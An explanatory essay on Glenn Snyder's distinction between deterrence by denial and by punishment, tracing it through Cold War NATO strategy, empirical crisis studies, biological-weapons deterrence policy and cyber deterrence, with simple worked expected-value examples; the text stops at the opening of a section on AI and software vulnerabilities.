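# Deterrence by denial and by punishment: Snyder's distinction in biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI policy

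## Snyder's two ways to deter an attack

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by changing what they expect the act to bring. A government can deter an attack by leading the attacker to expect that it will fail, which is deterrence by denial, or by threatening to harm the attacker in return even if the attack succeeds, which is deterrence by punishment. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction in a research monograph, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*, which Princeton University issued in January 1959. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, then used it in a general treatment of military policy. Snyder was writing about the armies and nuclear weapons of the Cold War, but the two terms are now also used in work on cyberattacks, biological weapons and, most recently, states' efforts to stop one another's artificial intelligence projects.

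Snyder's monograph grew out of the problem of how to protect Western Europe. NATO, the alliance that tied the United States to Western Europe from 1949, had far weaker ground forces than the Soviet Union, and the United States made up the difference with nuclear weapons. In January 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced a strategy of "massive retaliation", under which the United States would answer a large Soviet invasion with a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. This threat was easy to believe while the Soviet Union had no good way to strike back at American territory. After 1955 the Soviet Union began to deploy bombers with the necessary range, and in October 1957 it launched the Sputnik satellite. In *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Aihito Yamashita describes how Europeans then worried that the United States might not risk a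 nuclear attack on itself over a war that hadn't reached its own territory. The American threat had lost some of its credibility, meaning the adversary's belief that the defender can and will do what it says.

### Deterrence and defense

Snyder first separated deterrence from defense, which people tended to confuse. Deterrence, in a line that Yamashita quotes from Snyder, "works on the enemy's 'intentions'", while defense reduces the enemy's capability to do damage or take territory. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, drew the same contrast between fending off an assault and making someone afraid to attempt it. A measure can therefore deter attackers only if they know about it. A minefield that they can see may deter an invasion, but a secret one can only destroy tanks once the invasion has begun.

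The same army can both deter an attack and defend against one. Tanks near a border give a neighbor reason to expect that an invasion would fail, and they can fight if the neighbor invades anyway. According to Kirkus Reviews, Snyder thought that this had once been normal, but that the long-range bomber and then nuclear weapons had ended it. Eirik Torsvoll (2017), in a review of *Deterrence and Defense*, explains that a country may be able to repel an invasion without being able to do much harm to the invader's homeland, or may be able to wreck that homeland without being able to keep the invader out.

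Snyder wanted planners to value every force for both deterrence and defense. According to Torsvoll, his criterion is to minimize what the country spends on its forces plus the expected cost of an attack, which is roughly the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. Deterrence lowers the probability and defense lowers the damage. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has a 10 percent chance of happening and would cost 1,000, so its expected cost is 100. A missile force that halves the chance saves 50, and so does a shelter program that halves the damage. The cheaper of the two is the better buy, and a force that does some of each should be credited with both savings.

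### What goes into the attacker's decision

Drawing on Snyder's monograph, Yamashita compares deterrence by denial and by punishment on three points. The defender is more likely to carry out a threat of denial, because an army under attack will usually fight, whereas a government may well hold back from answering an invasion with nuclear weapons because it risks nuclear retaliation. Punishment, however, does far more harm. An attacker can also calculate the effect of denial more easily, since a good deal of information about armies is public, while nobody knows how much damage a nuclear war would do.

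Denial makes an attacker's risk easier to calculate, but not all Cold War Europeans saw this as an advantage. West Germany, which expected to be the battlefield, disliked the idea of meeting a Soviet invasion with conventional forces, partly because Moscow could then work out its risk in advance and might decide to accept it.

A small example with invented numbers shows where each method enters the attacker's decision. The prize is worth 100 to the attacker, and the attack has a 0.6 chance of success. The attempt costs 10 whatever happens. There is a 0.2 chance that the defender retaliates, and retaliation would cost the attacker 150. The attacker expects

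0.6 × 100 − 10 − 0.2 × 150 = 60 − 10 − 30 = 20.

If not attacking is worth 0, the attack goes ahead. The defender can deter it by denial, strengthening its border so that the chance of success drops to 0.3. The sum becomes 30 − 10 − 30 = −10, so the attacker does not attack. Alternatively, the defender can deter it by punishment, leaving the border alone and making retaliation more believable, which raises the chance of retaliation to 0.5. The sum becomes 60 − 10 − 75 = −25, which also deters the attack. Smaller changes would be enough, as long as the chance of success falls below 0.4 or the chance of retaliation rises above one third.

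All of these numbers are the attacker's beliefs. If the defender strengthens its border in secret, the true chance of success is 0.3, but the attacker still believes it is 0.6, expects a gain of 20, and attacks. The defense will probably defeat the attack, but it did not deter it. The attacker's decision also depends on the value it gives to doing nothing, which is 0 here. A government that expects its position to get much worse if it does nothing might put that value at −40, and then neither the stronger border nor the more believable threat would deter it.

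In *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, the economist Keisuke Nakao (2019) described the choice in much the same way. Denial lowers the attacker's chance of winning, and punishment raises the cost of fighting. He then asked how a defender with a fixed budget should divide it between the two. In his model, the stronger army has a disproportionate advantage in battle, so a little denial against a powerful army achieves almost nothing, and extra denial adds little once the defender is already very likely to win. Each unit of punishment adds the same amount to the attacker's costs.

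This gives three ranges. With Nakao's illustrative numbers, a defender should spend its whole budget on punishment if that budget is less than about three quarters of the aggressor's fighting strength, all of it on denial if it is between that level and about 1.4 times the aggressor's strength, and some on each if it is larger. Nakao's examples are North Korea in the lowest range; Germany, Italy and Japan in the middle; and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council in the highest. The result deserves some caution because the model assumes that punishment follows every attack, which leaves out the doubt that worried NATO (the 0.2 in the example above).

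### How local forces change a nuclear threat

Because of that doubt, the two methods interact. Snyder argued that troops on the spot could make a nuclear threat more or less credible, depending on their number and apparent purpose.

The best-known way to strengthen the threat is the tripwire. A modest American force near the border could not stop the Soviet army, but an invasion would have to go through it, and the deaths of American soldiers would make an American nuclear response more likely. In the example, such a force might reduce the attacker's chance of success only from 0.6 to 0.55 while raising the chance of retaliation from 0.2 to 0.5. The attacker then expects 55 − 10 − 75 = −30. This is 50 points lower than before, and 45 of those points come from punishment, even though the force is made up of ordinary soldiers holding ground.

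Yamashita lists two more of Snyder's ways to strengthen the threat. One is to have enough troops to prevent a quick seizure of territory, since a threat to retaliate is unlikely to make an occupier leave once the occupation is established. The other involves tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for use on or near the battlefield. They make the larger threat more credible if they look like a step toward all-out war, but less credible if they look like equipment for a war limited to Europe.

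Local forces weaken the nuclear threat when they grow so large that they suggest the defender wants to avoid nuclear war altogether. According to Yamashita's summary of Snyder, building NATO's conventional forces up to 40 divisions could strengthen the threat, but going further could weaken it. A long conventional war also weakens it, because leaders have time to think about using nuclear weapons and grow wary of doing so. In the earlier example, if a big buildup cut the attacker's chance of success to 0.45 but also persuaded the attacker that the chance of retaliation had fallen to 0.1, the attacker would expect 45 − 10 − 15 = 20, the same as before the buildup.

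NATO members argued about this for years. In February 1962 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced "flexible response", a strategy of meeting an invasion first with conventional forces and escalating only if they proved insufficient. Europeans suspected that stronger conventional forces would make American nuclear retaliation less credible and a war confined to Europe more likely. The alliance adopted the strategy only in December 1967, and Yamashita reads it as a compromise that resolved neither worry. The two sides disagreed about what Soviet leaders would conclude from a larger NATO army, and neither had a way to find out.

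### Is punishment just another kind of denial?

One objection to the distinction is that punishment is a form of denial. Attackers seldom want conquest regardless of their losses. If the aim is conquest with acceptable losses, then retaliation that makes the losses unacceptable also denies the attacker that aim. The worked example seems to support this objection, since it combines everything into a single sum and the attacker has no reason to care which term made the sum negative.

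Snyder himself conceded that "an absolutely sharp distinction between the punishment and denial functions cannot be made," in a sentence that Yamashita quotes. An army that blocks an invasion also punishes the invader by killing its soldiers. Some weapons can serve either purpose, such as the cruise missiles and multi-role fighters that Nakao mentions.

The distinction survives the objection because the two methods fail in different ways. Once deterrence has failed, an army under attack still has a good reason to fight, since fighting may save the territory. Retaliating for a city already lost does not bring it back and may lead to the loss of another. An attacker can foresee this, which is why Snyder, as Nakao notes, counted the difficulty of committing credibly to retaliation among the drawbacks of punishment. Denial fails when the attacker is overconfident about the fighting or finds a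 way around the defenses. Punishment can fail against an attacker who is rightly sure of winning, if that attacker doubts the defender's will to retaliate, does not much mind the threatened harm, or expects to escape attribution (the defender's establishing who carried out the attack). Extra troops on the border are a remedy for failures of denial but may do nothing for failures of punishment, and Snyder thought that past a certain number they could make the latter worse.

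The objection also uses "aim" too broadly, to mean everything the attacker cares about. Snyder's distinction requires only a narrower sense, in which the aim is what the attack is meant to get, such as a province. A defender who loses the province and then retaliates has punished the attacker but has not denied it the province.

### Denial of means

Writers after Snyder have also used "denial" to mean withholding or destroying what an adversary needs in order to act at all, such as a dangerous pathogen or a supply of advanced computer chips. This denial of means differs from deterrence by denial, which convinces an attacker who is still able to try that trying is pointless. By Snyder's definitions, denial of means is closer to defense because it removes the ability to try, and it can do so without changing anyone's mind.

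Restricting an attacker's means can still deter, if the would-be attacker knows about the restriction. In the worked example, if controls on the necessary materials raise the cost of an attempt from 10 to above 30, the expected gain disappears, and an attacker who anticipates this will not try. But an attacker who tries to get the materials and cannot find a seller has been blocked but not deterred. They still intend to attack, and could become a danger again if a seller appears. Sabotage of a rival's project is similarly ambiguous, because the damage itself removes means, while the prospect of further damage may persuade the rival to stop.

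### What past crises show

Political scientists have used the historical record to try to find out which kind of military strength deters attacks. In *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, Huth and Russett (1984) collected 54 cases from 1900 to 1980 in which one state threatened to attack another, and a third state, the defender, tried to prevent the attack with a threat of its own. They left out cases in which either the attacker or the defender made no open threat, such as North Korea's invasion of South Korea in 1950, before which the United States had made no threat to defend the South.

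Huth and Russett found that deterrence succeeded more often when the local military balance favored the defender, and when the defender had close economic and political ties to the state it was protecting. Success was not systematically associated with the overall strategic balance or with the defender's possession of nuclear weapons. Of their four measures of power, local strength was by far the best predictor when each was used alone. *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (Huth, 1988) examined 58 cases and found that deterrence was stronger where the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory.

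This looks like good evidence for denial over punishment, but there are two reasons to discount it somewhat. The first is that attackers choose which crises to start. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, reanalyzed the set of 58 with a model in which a challenger decides whether to make a threat, the defender decides whether to respond, and the challenger then decides whether to carry out the threat. The challenger can see the military balance before making any threat. If the defender is clearly stronger, the challenger will tend to make threats only over something the defender may not care about, and will back off if the defender unexpectedly shows that it does care. The record then contains many successes for strong defenders, but the immediate cause of each success is the surprise about the defender's interest. Attacks that the defender's strength discouraged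 from the outset never became crises, so they are not in the data.

The second reason is that the finding about nuclear weapons has not held up. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, reanalyzed the 58 crises, which took place between 1885 and 1983. Of these, 24 ended in an attack. Earlier tests had used standard statistical methods that don't account for each side anticipating what the other will do. Signorino and Tarar instead estimated a model in which the attacker weighs how likely the defender is to fight. They measured the immediate local balance as the ratio of ground troops that each side could send into battle at once. A balance that favored the defender made war less attractive to the attacker, as in the earlier tests, but so did the defender's nuclear weapons. Huth (1990), in *The Extended Deterrent Value of Nuclear Weapons*,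 had already found that nuclear weapons help to deter states that have none.

Signorino and Tarar's model matches the attacker's decision in over 96 percent of the crises, but it has 21 estimated coefficients for 58 cases and was fitted to those same cases, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. Their estimate for nuclear weapons is also less certain than their estimate for the local balance. Like Huth and Russett, they study only crises that were already under way, so Fearon's problem remains.

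Still, a better local balance for the defender was associated with successful deterrence in every one of these tests. Signorino and Tarar also found that defenders with a better local balance were more likely to fight for the state they were protecting. Strong local forces may therefore have deterred attackers partly by making victory doubtful and partly, as with the tripwire, by making the defender's promise to go to war easier to believe.

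## Deterring biological attacks

A biological weapon uses a disease or a toxin to harm people. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned such weapons since 1975, but it has no system for checking that countries comply, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a medical one. In the introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection edited by Nathan Paxton (2024), Paxton and Jaime Yassif cite a historical study that concluded 23 countries have had, or probably had, a biological weapons program at some time since 1915.

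To make a biological attack fail, a country has to keep the disease from spreading widely or from killing many of the people it infects. In *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*, Parthemore and Weber (2021) proposed that the United States become so good at this that attackers would see no point in trying. Andy Weber ran the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs as an assistant secretary of defense from 2009 to 2014, and Christine Parthemore had been a senior adviser in the same office. They wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic, when several analysts feared that the poor American response would tempt hostile governments to try biological weapons.

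### How a defender could make an attack futile

The defender first has to notice that something is spreading. Genetic sequencing, which reads a pathogen's genetic code, can detect a germ that nobody was looking for. Parthemore and Weber suggest running it continuously on wastewater from ships, military bases and large cities, which might reveal a pathogen before the people carrying it feel ill. In the interview *Andy Weber on rendering bioweapons obsolete* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Weber imagined people breathing into a tube at home each morning, with the results going to a public health network. Weber said sequencing could already check a patient for 300 known pathogens within 24 hours, and for unknown ones too.

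Once laboratories have the pathogen's genetic sequence, they can design a test for the disease. South Korea developed one for COVID-19 in two weeks. With a test, a military commander can find out who is infected, give out any drugs known to prevent the disease, and keep people on base until the danger is clearer.

The code is also the starting point for a vaccine. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that cause the body to make a protein from the pathogen, so a manufacturer can target a new disease by changing the instructions and keeping the production process. For COVID-19, one candidate was ready for clinical trials in just over a month. Parthemore and Weber say discovery, testing and approval took about 11 months, compared with the usual ten years or more. Weber told Wiblin and Harris that his goal was a usable countermeasure within days, or a month at most.

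The difference between 11 months and one month matters a great deal for deterrence, because attackers differ in how long they need an outbreak to last. A government that wants to cripple a rival's economy needs a long outbreak, but one that wants to empty an airbase in the first week of a war needs only a few days of illness, and no vaccine developed after the attack will arrive in time to prevent that.

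Protective equipment and stored medicines have to protect people during those first days. The clearest case is anthrax, which doesn't pass from person to person but could kill millions in a large release over a city. Parthemore and Weber think that protective gear and antibiotics already in place, plans for using them quickly, and widespread vaccination could greatly reduce the toll.

The last part of the proposal is to let adversaries see these defenses. From 2011 to 2015, the United States and South Korea practiced responding to a North Korean biological attack in exercises called Able Response. According to Parthemore and Weber, the exercises were meant both to protect people and to make North Korea doubt that an attack was worth launching. Without some display of this kind, good biodefense limits the damage from an attack but doesn't influence the decision to launch one.

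### Nuclear threats against biological attack

Parthemore and Weber also wanted the United States to stop using nuclear weapons to deter biological attacks. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review had described nuclear forces as a hedge against several non-nuclear dangers, including biological ones. In Defense News in October 2021, they gave two reasons against this policy. One was the risk of a mistake. Nearly two years after COVID-19 appeared, US intelligence agencies still couldn't say with high certainty whether it came from nature or from a laboratory accident, while China, Iran and Russia were accusing the United States of creating it. A similar dispute during a military crisis could end in a nuclear strike over a natural outbreak.

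They also doubted that adversaries believe the threat, but this argument is weaker than the one about mistakes. Their evidence was that several chemical attacks and many serious cyberattacks had taken place while the policy was in force, and that the State Department had concluded that North Korea and Russia have offensive biological programs. However, the chemical attacks were small, whereas the nuclear threat concerns attacks on a strategic scale, and a country can keep a weapons program while being deterred from using the weapons.

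They would keep the threat of conventional retaliation, so their proposal does not rely on denial alone. Eva Siegmann, in the European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* (2024), went further and called deterrence by punishment inapplicable to biological attacks because they are so hard to trace. Siegmann added that nuclear threats of this sort weaken the taboo on nuclear use. The Biden administration's 2022 review, however, did not limit the role of nuclear weapons to deterring nuclear attack.

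Supporters of nuclear threats often point to Iraq. In January 1991, days before a US-led coalition attacked Iraqi forces in Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay a terrible price if it used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher writing in Paxton's collection, describes the American warnings at the time as veiled threats of nuclear retaliation. Iraq had produced large amounts of anthrax and botulinum toxin but didn't use them.

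But Iraq did set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, which the same letter had warned against in the same terms. Its biological weapons were also very poor. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programs, explains in Paxton's collection that Iraq had no expert in drying the agents, so it loaded them as liquids into bombs built for chemical weapons. These exploded on impact, which would have destroyed most of the contents. Iraqi leaders may have held back because they feared punishment, because they expected the weapons to fail, or because the coalition was fighting only to free Kuwait and they could hope to stay in power if they showed restraint. This one case can't show how much each reason mattered.

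The Gulf War suggests that a threat need not be sincere to have a chance of working. James Baker, the secretary of state at the time, later wrote that Bush had privately decided not to answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons. Iraq was also in an unusual position for a biological attacker, because it was already openly at war with the coalition and could hardly have hoped that anyone would blame somebody else.

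### An attacker who expects to stay hidden

Participants at a biosecurity workshop held by CGSR, a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, noted that biological weapons are widely expected to be used covertly (CGSR, 2026).

In the worked example, cutting the chance of success to 0.3 deterred the attacker only because a 0.2 chance of retaliation, costing 150, took off another 30. An attacker who expects never to be identified can ignore retaliation, and the sum becomes

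0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20.

Without the threat of retaliation, the attack is worthwhile again. To deter this attacker by denial alone, the defender has to reduce the attack's chance of success to below 0.1, rather than below 0.4. Attribution therefore matters even to a government that relies mainly on its defenses, because without it those defenses have to be far better.

Attribution need not be certain to deter an attack. The chance of retaliation is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker multiplied by the chance that it then retaliates. If an attack has a 0.3 chance of success, the attacker is deterred when that product is above about 0.13. A victim that is sure to retaliate once it identifies the attacker therefore needs only a 14 percent chance of doing so. If the victim has just a one in four chance of retaliating after identifying the attacker, it needs better than a 53 percent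 chance of identification.

A victim might have many reasons not to act. Amanda Moodie Muldowney, also in Paxton's collection, builds on a 1961 article by the strategist Fred Iklé about what happens after someone detects an arms control violation. A government may not want to reveal how weak its health system was, and its public may oppose a war. It can't lawfully reply with biological weapons. The UN Security Council may not help either, since Russia repeatedly vetoed action against Syria over chemical attacks. Lewis points out that a country as powerful as the United States needs only enough evidence to convince itself, while a weaker victim has to persuade others to act for it.

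Lewis also describes how attribution can deter without retaliation. Some attacks are useful only if the culprit stays hidden, such as one meant to start a war between two rivals by making one appear to have attacked the other. If the attack has a 0.3 chance of working and the victim has a 0.7 chance of exposing the real culprit, the plan has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of success, and its expected value to the attacker is 9 − 10 = −1. Lewis calls this deterrence by denial, which is consistent with Snyder's definition.

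Lewis guesses that better attribution would reduce biological weapons activity worldwide by 10 to 25 percent, because about half of the appeal of these weapons lies in covert use and attribution could remove at most half of that. Lewis calls this speculation, and no data exist to test it. Attackers can also redesign their weapons to mislead investigators, although this costs money and may make the weapons less effective.

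### Can defenses be good enough?

The National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026) takes a more cautious position than Parthemore and Weber do. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, funded the study, which drew on interviews and two expert workshops held in 2025. The researchers concluded that the United States has no complete strategy for deterring biological attacks. They consider it risky to rely on denial alone, because whole populations are hard to protect, but they also think weak attribution undermines punishment.

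Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues against denial in more detail, and directly against Parthemore and Weber. Credible denial, on this account, requires at least five things: surveillance that quickly finds and identifies the germ, a health system that can cope with a long emergency, drug companies that can adapt fast, coordination across all levels of government, and a public that cooperates. COVID-19 exposed failures in most of them. BioWatch, a network of air sensors that the government set up after the attacks of 2001, still produced false alarms two decades later, and staff still had to carry its filters to a laboratory. In 2024 officials estimated that manufacturers could make 125 million doses of bird flu vaccine within 130 days, enough, at two doses each, for less than a fifth of Americans.

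If all five have to work for the defense to hold, each works 90 percent of the time, and they fail independently, then the attacker has a 41 percent chance of success. To get that below the 10 percent needed against a hidden attacker, each would have to work about 98 percent of the time. This rough calculation overstates the attacker's chances in one respect, because a failure in one place usually weakens a response without ruining it.

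It also assumes that the weapon works, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history gives good reason to doubt that. Germs are fragile and change as people grow, store and spray them. The American program ran for 27 years and cost about $700 million but produced only a small arsenal of bombs. At Vector, a Soviet laboratory, experienced virologists needed five years to develop a production process for a smallpox weapon that other Soviet scientists had already designed. If an attacker's weapon has a one in five chance of working, the 0.41 falls to about 0.08, and even the hidden attacker is deterred, more by the difficulty of making the weapon than by the biodefense.

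Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes that governments publicize how difficult biological weapons are to make, a policy called "biodissuasion", and presents it as an alternative to deterrence by denial. In Snyder's terms it is still deterrence by denial, but it aims to discourage groups from developing a weapon rather than from using one. A 1999 al Qaeda memo provides some support for the policy. In it, deputy leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons because its enemies kept saying they were easy to make.

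Advances in AI could make such a campaign less convincing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in 2024 that language models supply information but not laboratory skill, such as knowing how hard to press when crushing cells. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. Both findings can be true, because carrying out a plan still takes laboratory skill. But a good plan may make a would-be attacker more confident than the history warrants, and therefore harder to deter.

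Boasting about defenses carries risks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns that other countries may mistake military biodefense for weapons work, or pretend to, as Russia has for years with US-funded laboratories in former Soviet states. A government that claims to be ready when it plainly isn't may also attract an attack. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would still improve disease detection and response, but for both reasons would put that work under a civilian health agency.

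### American policy in 2026

On March 12, 2026, the National Defense University and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency launched the framework before more than 100 officials and experts. Tune (2026), in *DTRA, NDU Host High-Stakes Rollout of New Biological Weapons Deterrence Framework*, reports that the panel centered on a "denial defense", meaning a coordinated effort to convince adversaries that a biological attack would gain them nothing. Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary of war responsible for nuclear deterrence and biological defense, gave the keynote and promised punishment: "those who employ biological weapons will regret their choice." (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

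The plan that Tune describes would deny an attacker three things. Training and disease surveillance reduce the effect of an attack. Programs that secure pathogens and limit the spread of expertise deny access to the weapon, which is denial of means. Better attribution takes away anonymity and would also make Kadlec's promise believable. The two halves of the policy thus support each other, as long as adversaries think the United States can trace an attack.

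The framework adds a third method, encouraging restraint, to denial and punishment. In American military doctrine, this means convincing adversaries that they will be acceptably well off if they don't attack. In the worked example, if a government that feared an invasion comes to believe that nobody plans one, the value of doing nothing rises, perhaps from −40 back toward 0. The same defenses might then be enough to deter it.

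Less than three weeks after the launch, DiEuliis and Giordano (2026), in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, argued that denial comes too late. DiEuliis helped write the framework, and Giordano heads the university center that introduced it. Detection may miss a new agent, they wrote, and an attack can weaken the armed forces and the country while countermeasures are still being developed and distributed. They want governments to disrupt weapons programs much earlier, with export controls, sanctions, equipment seizures, visa limits, and cyber operations against research systems.

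Most of this is denial of means, so it deters only governments that expect it to make a program too expensive. Governments can disrupt a program early without having to trace an attack, but they need to know who has a program, and they have been badly wrong about this. One justification for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was a defector's story about mobile biological weapons laboratories that, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts, never existed. DiEuliis and Giordano themselves caution that pressure could drive programs further into hiding or hold back useful research.

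Whether adversaries find any of this credible depends partly on money and staff. Parthemore and Weber complained in 2021 that the Pentagon's first budget under President Biden cut its main program for reducing biological threats abroad by nearly 45 percent. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2026 on cuts to the Trump administration's biodefense staff. An official told the paper that the administration's commitment was "clear and ongoing" but didn't answer questions about the staffing changes.

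### Terrorists and protective stockpiles

Deterrence by denial assumes that the attacker has an aim that good defenses can frustrate. Governments usually do, but some terrorist groups would be satisfied with almost any harm, and a defense that reduces a catastrophe to a small outbreak wouldn't deter them. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed only five people but caused alarm across the United States.

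Suppose defenses cut the chance of a mass outbreak to 0.05 but leave a 0.5 chance that some people fall ill. A state that wants only the mass outbreak expects 5 − 10 = −5 and is deterred. A group that values any illness at 100 expects 50 − 10 = 40 and attacks. Punishment may not help either, since, as Lewis notes, terrorist groups tend to claim their attacks and individual attackers may not care whether they survive. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, in Paxton's collection, therefore recommend changing the incentives of states and keeping materials, equipment and expertise away from terrorists.

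That second policy blocks terrorists without necessarily deterring them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons from 1990 to 1995 and failed at every stage. In 1995 its members attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent instead. Denial can still have some effect on terrorists because they can choose between weapons. A biological attack has to look better to them than a bombing, not merely better than doing nothing. If the group in the example expects 45 from a bombing, it will prefer that to the 40 it expects from spreading disease, and the defender will have deterred the biological attack but not the bombing.

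Stockpiles of protective equipment, which the European Leadership Network article recommends, are useful against both kinds of attacker. A good respirator filters out airborne germs of any kind, so it can protect people before anyone has identified the disease. Stored respirators are therefore one of the few measures that could frustrate a government hoping to disable an airbase for a week, provided that the government knows about them and the people on the base have enough warning to put them on. They are also harder to mistake for weapons work than a military laboratory is. A terrorist group that wants any harm at all will probably ignore them, but by Snyder's criterion of expected cost they may still be worth buying, because fewer people will die if the group attacks.

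## Deterring cyberattacks and the misuse of AI models

Early writers on cyberattacks borrowed their ideas about deterrence from nuclear strategy, so they thought mostly about retaliation. Lonergan (2021), in *Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace*, argued that this approach doesn't suit computer networks and that denial would work better. Hackers work in secret, and a victim may need months to find out who they were. Lonergan and Montgomery (2022), in *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?*, add that a threat to hack back is hard to believe. Cyber operations do little damage compared with other weapons, and an adversary may misread them. A government also can't easily demonstrate a cyber weapon in advance, because the adversary could then fix the flaw it exploits.

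Denial is also difficult because a hacker loses very little when an attack fails. An army that loses a battle loses soldiers and tanks, but a hacker can usually try again the next day. If each attempt costs 1, rather than the 10 in the earlier example, and has a 10 percent chance of winning the prize of 100, then each attempt is worth 10 − 1 = 9 on average. A hacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Stronger defenses alone would deter this hacker only if they cut the chance of success per attempt to below 1 percent.

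Lonergan's version of denial therefore relies more on operations against the hackers' own tools and networks than on better defenses. If these operations raise the cost of an attempt from 1 to 12, the attempt is worth 10 − 12 = −2. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, give an example from March 2022, when the FBI dismantled CyclopsBlink, a network of hijacked computers that Russia had assembled but not yet used against American interests. Dismantling it was denial of means, and would also have deterred Russian hackers if they concluded that the next network wouldn't last long enough to be worth building.

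The political scientist Joseph Nye, in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019), compared the task to deterring crime, which governments can reduce but not eliminate. Nye counted four ways to do it, of which punishment and denial are two. The third is entanglement: an attacker that depends on the victim, for instance through trade, would hurt itself by doing serious damage. The fourth is norms, shared taboos that an attacker loses standing by breaking. Nye considered attribution crucial for punishment but unimportant for denial and entanglement. (Norms presumably need it too, since nobody can think less of an unknown attacker.)

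Nye also expected different attackers to respond to different methods. Good defenses discourage many criminals, but a major intelligence agency can get through most of them with enough time, so deterring a state also requires some threat of punishment. In *What Has Changed About Deterrence in the Cyber Age?*, written in Japanese for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Kaneko (2026) likewise considers it nearly impossible to prevent all attacks, and describes a trend toward reducing the attacker's chances of success continuously and in several layers.

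### Attackers whom the victim could name

Being able to identify an attacker is not enough to deter an attack. North Korea has stolen large amounts of digital money, and Fischerkeller and colleagues write that the thefts help pay for its nuclear and missile programs. Other governments know who is responsible, but they have little left to threaten because North Korea has few links to the world economy and is already under heavy sanctions. If identification is certain but further punishment would reduce the attacker's expected gain by only 15, then even a 0.3 chance of success leaves an expected gain of 30 − 10 − 15 = 5, and the attack goes ahead.

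The United States failed to deter Russia's interference in its 2016 presidential election, which included stealing data from the Democratic National Committee, for a different reason. Nye places the interference in a gray area short of an armed attack, where the victim has no obvious response to threaten. Vladimir Putin may also have thought he was retaliating. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, cite the US intelligence agencies' finding that he blamed the United States for two earlier embarrassments, the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal. (This is Jack Snyder, not Glenn.) A leader who believes his country is already under attack will see little value in holding back, which makes him harder to deter.

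### The case for constant engagement

Fischerkeller and colleagues conclude that deterrence is the wrong strategy for everyday cyber conflict. Rival states' networks are always connected, and each state can exploit the other's weaknesses every day. A government that waits and threatens to react will lose a little at a time. Fifty thefts worth 2 each add up to the prize of 100, but each may seem too small to justify retaliation. Fischerkeller and colleagues want governments to act continuously instead, by studying adversaries' tools, warning potential victims and disrupting operations. US Cyber Command adopted this approach, called persistent engagement, in 2018. Fischerkeller and colleagues accept that deterrence may still work against cyberattacks as destructive as an armed attack.

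Nye calls this a false choice, because disrupting hackers makes their work harder and so helps to deter them. Part of the disagreement is about words. Fischerkeller and colleagues grant that constant disruption might produce a "deterrent effect", but don't want to call it a deterrence strategy. In Snyder's sense, disruption deters only hackers who hold back because they expect more of it, not those who have merely lost their servers.

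There is also disagreement about results. Healey and Snyder point out that the number and severity of attacks by states have not obviously fallen after eight years of persistent engagement. By contrast, China greatly reduced its theft of American companies' secrets after the Obama administration, from 2013, made the thefts a central issue in relations with China. Unlike North Korea, China had a valuable relationship with the United States to lose.

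This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, since attacks might have grown even faster without Cyber Command's operations. In *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder* (2026), Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett note that many countries' cyber strategies now draw on their theory. That is evidence that the theory is influential, but not that attacks have fallen.

American policy combines all of these methods. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), released on March 6, promises to defeat hackers before they get into American networks, to "erode their capacity and capabilities", and to "raise the costs for their aggression". The first is defense, which can deter by denial if hackers expect it to work. The second is denial of means, and the third is punishment. The punishment need not be a cyberattack, because the administration does not limit its responses to the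 "cyber realm", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) explains. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six parts resembles earlier policy.

The administration also wants companies to help identify and disrupt hackers' networks. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said this would benefit all Americans by deterring cybercrime (Geller 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). But Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report, that the United States has neither adequate defenses nor a credible deterrent against Chinese hackers.

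### Does AI help the defender or the attacker?

Hackers often break into computer systems through flaws in software, and AI models have become very good at finding them. Defenders can fix the flaws they find, which makes attacks less likely to succeed, but attackers who find a flaw first can exploit it until it is fixed.

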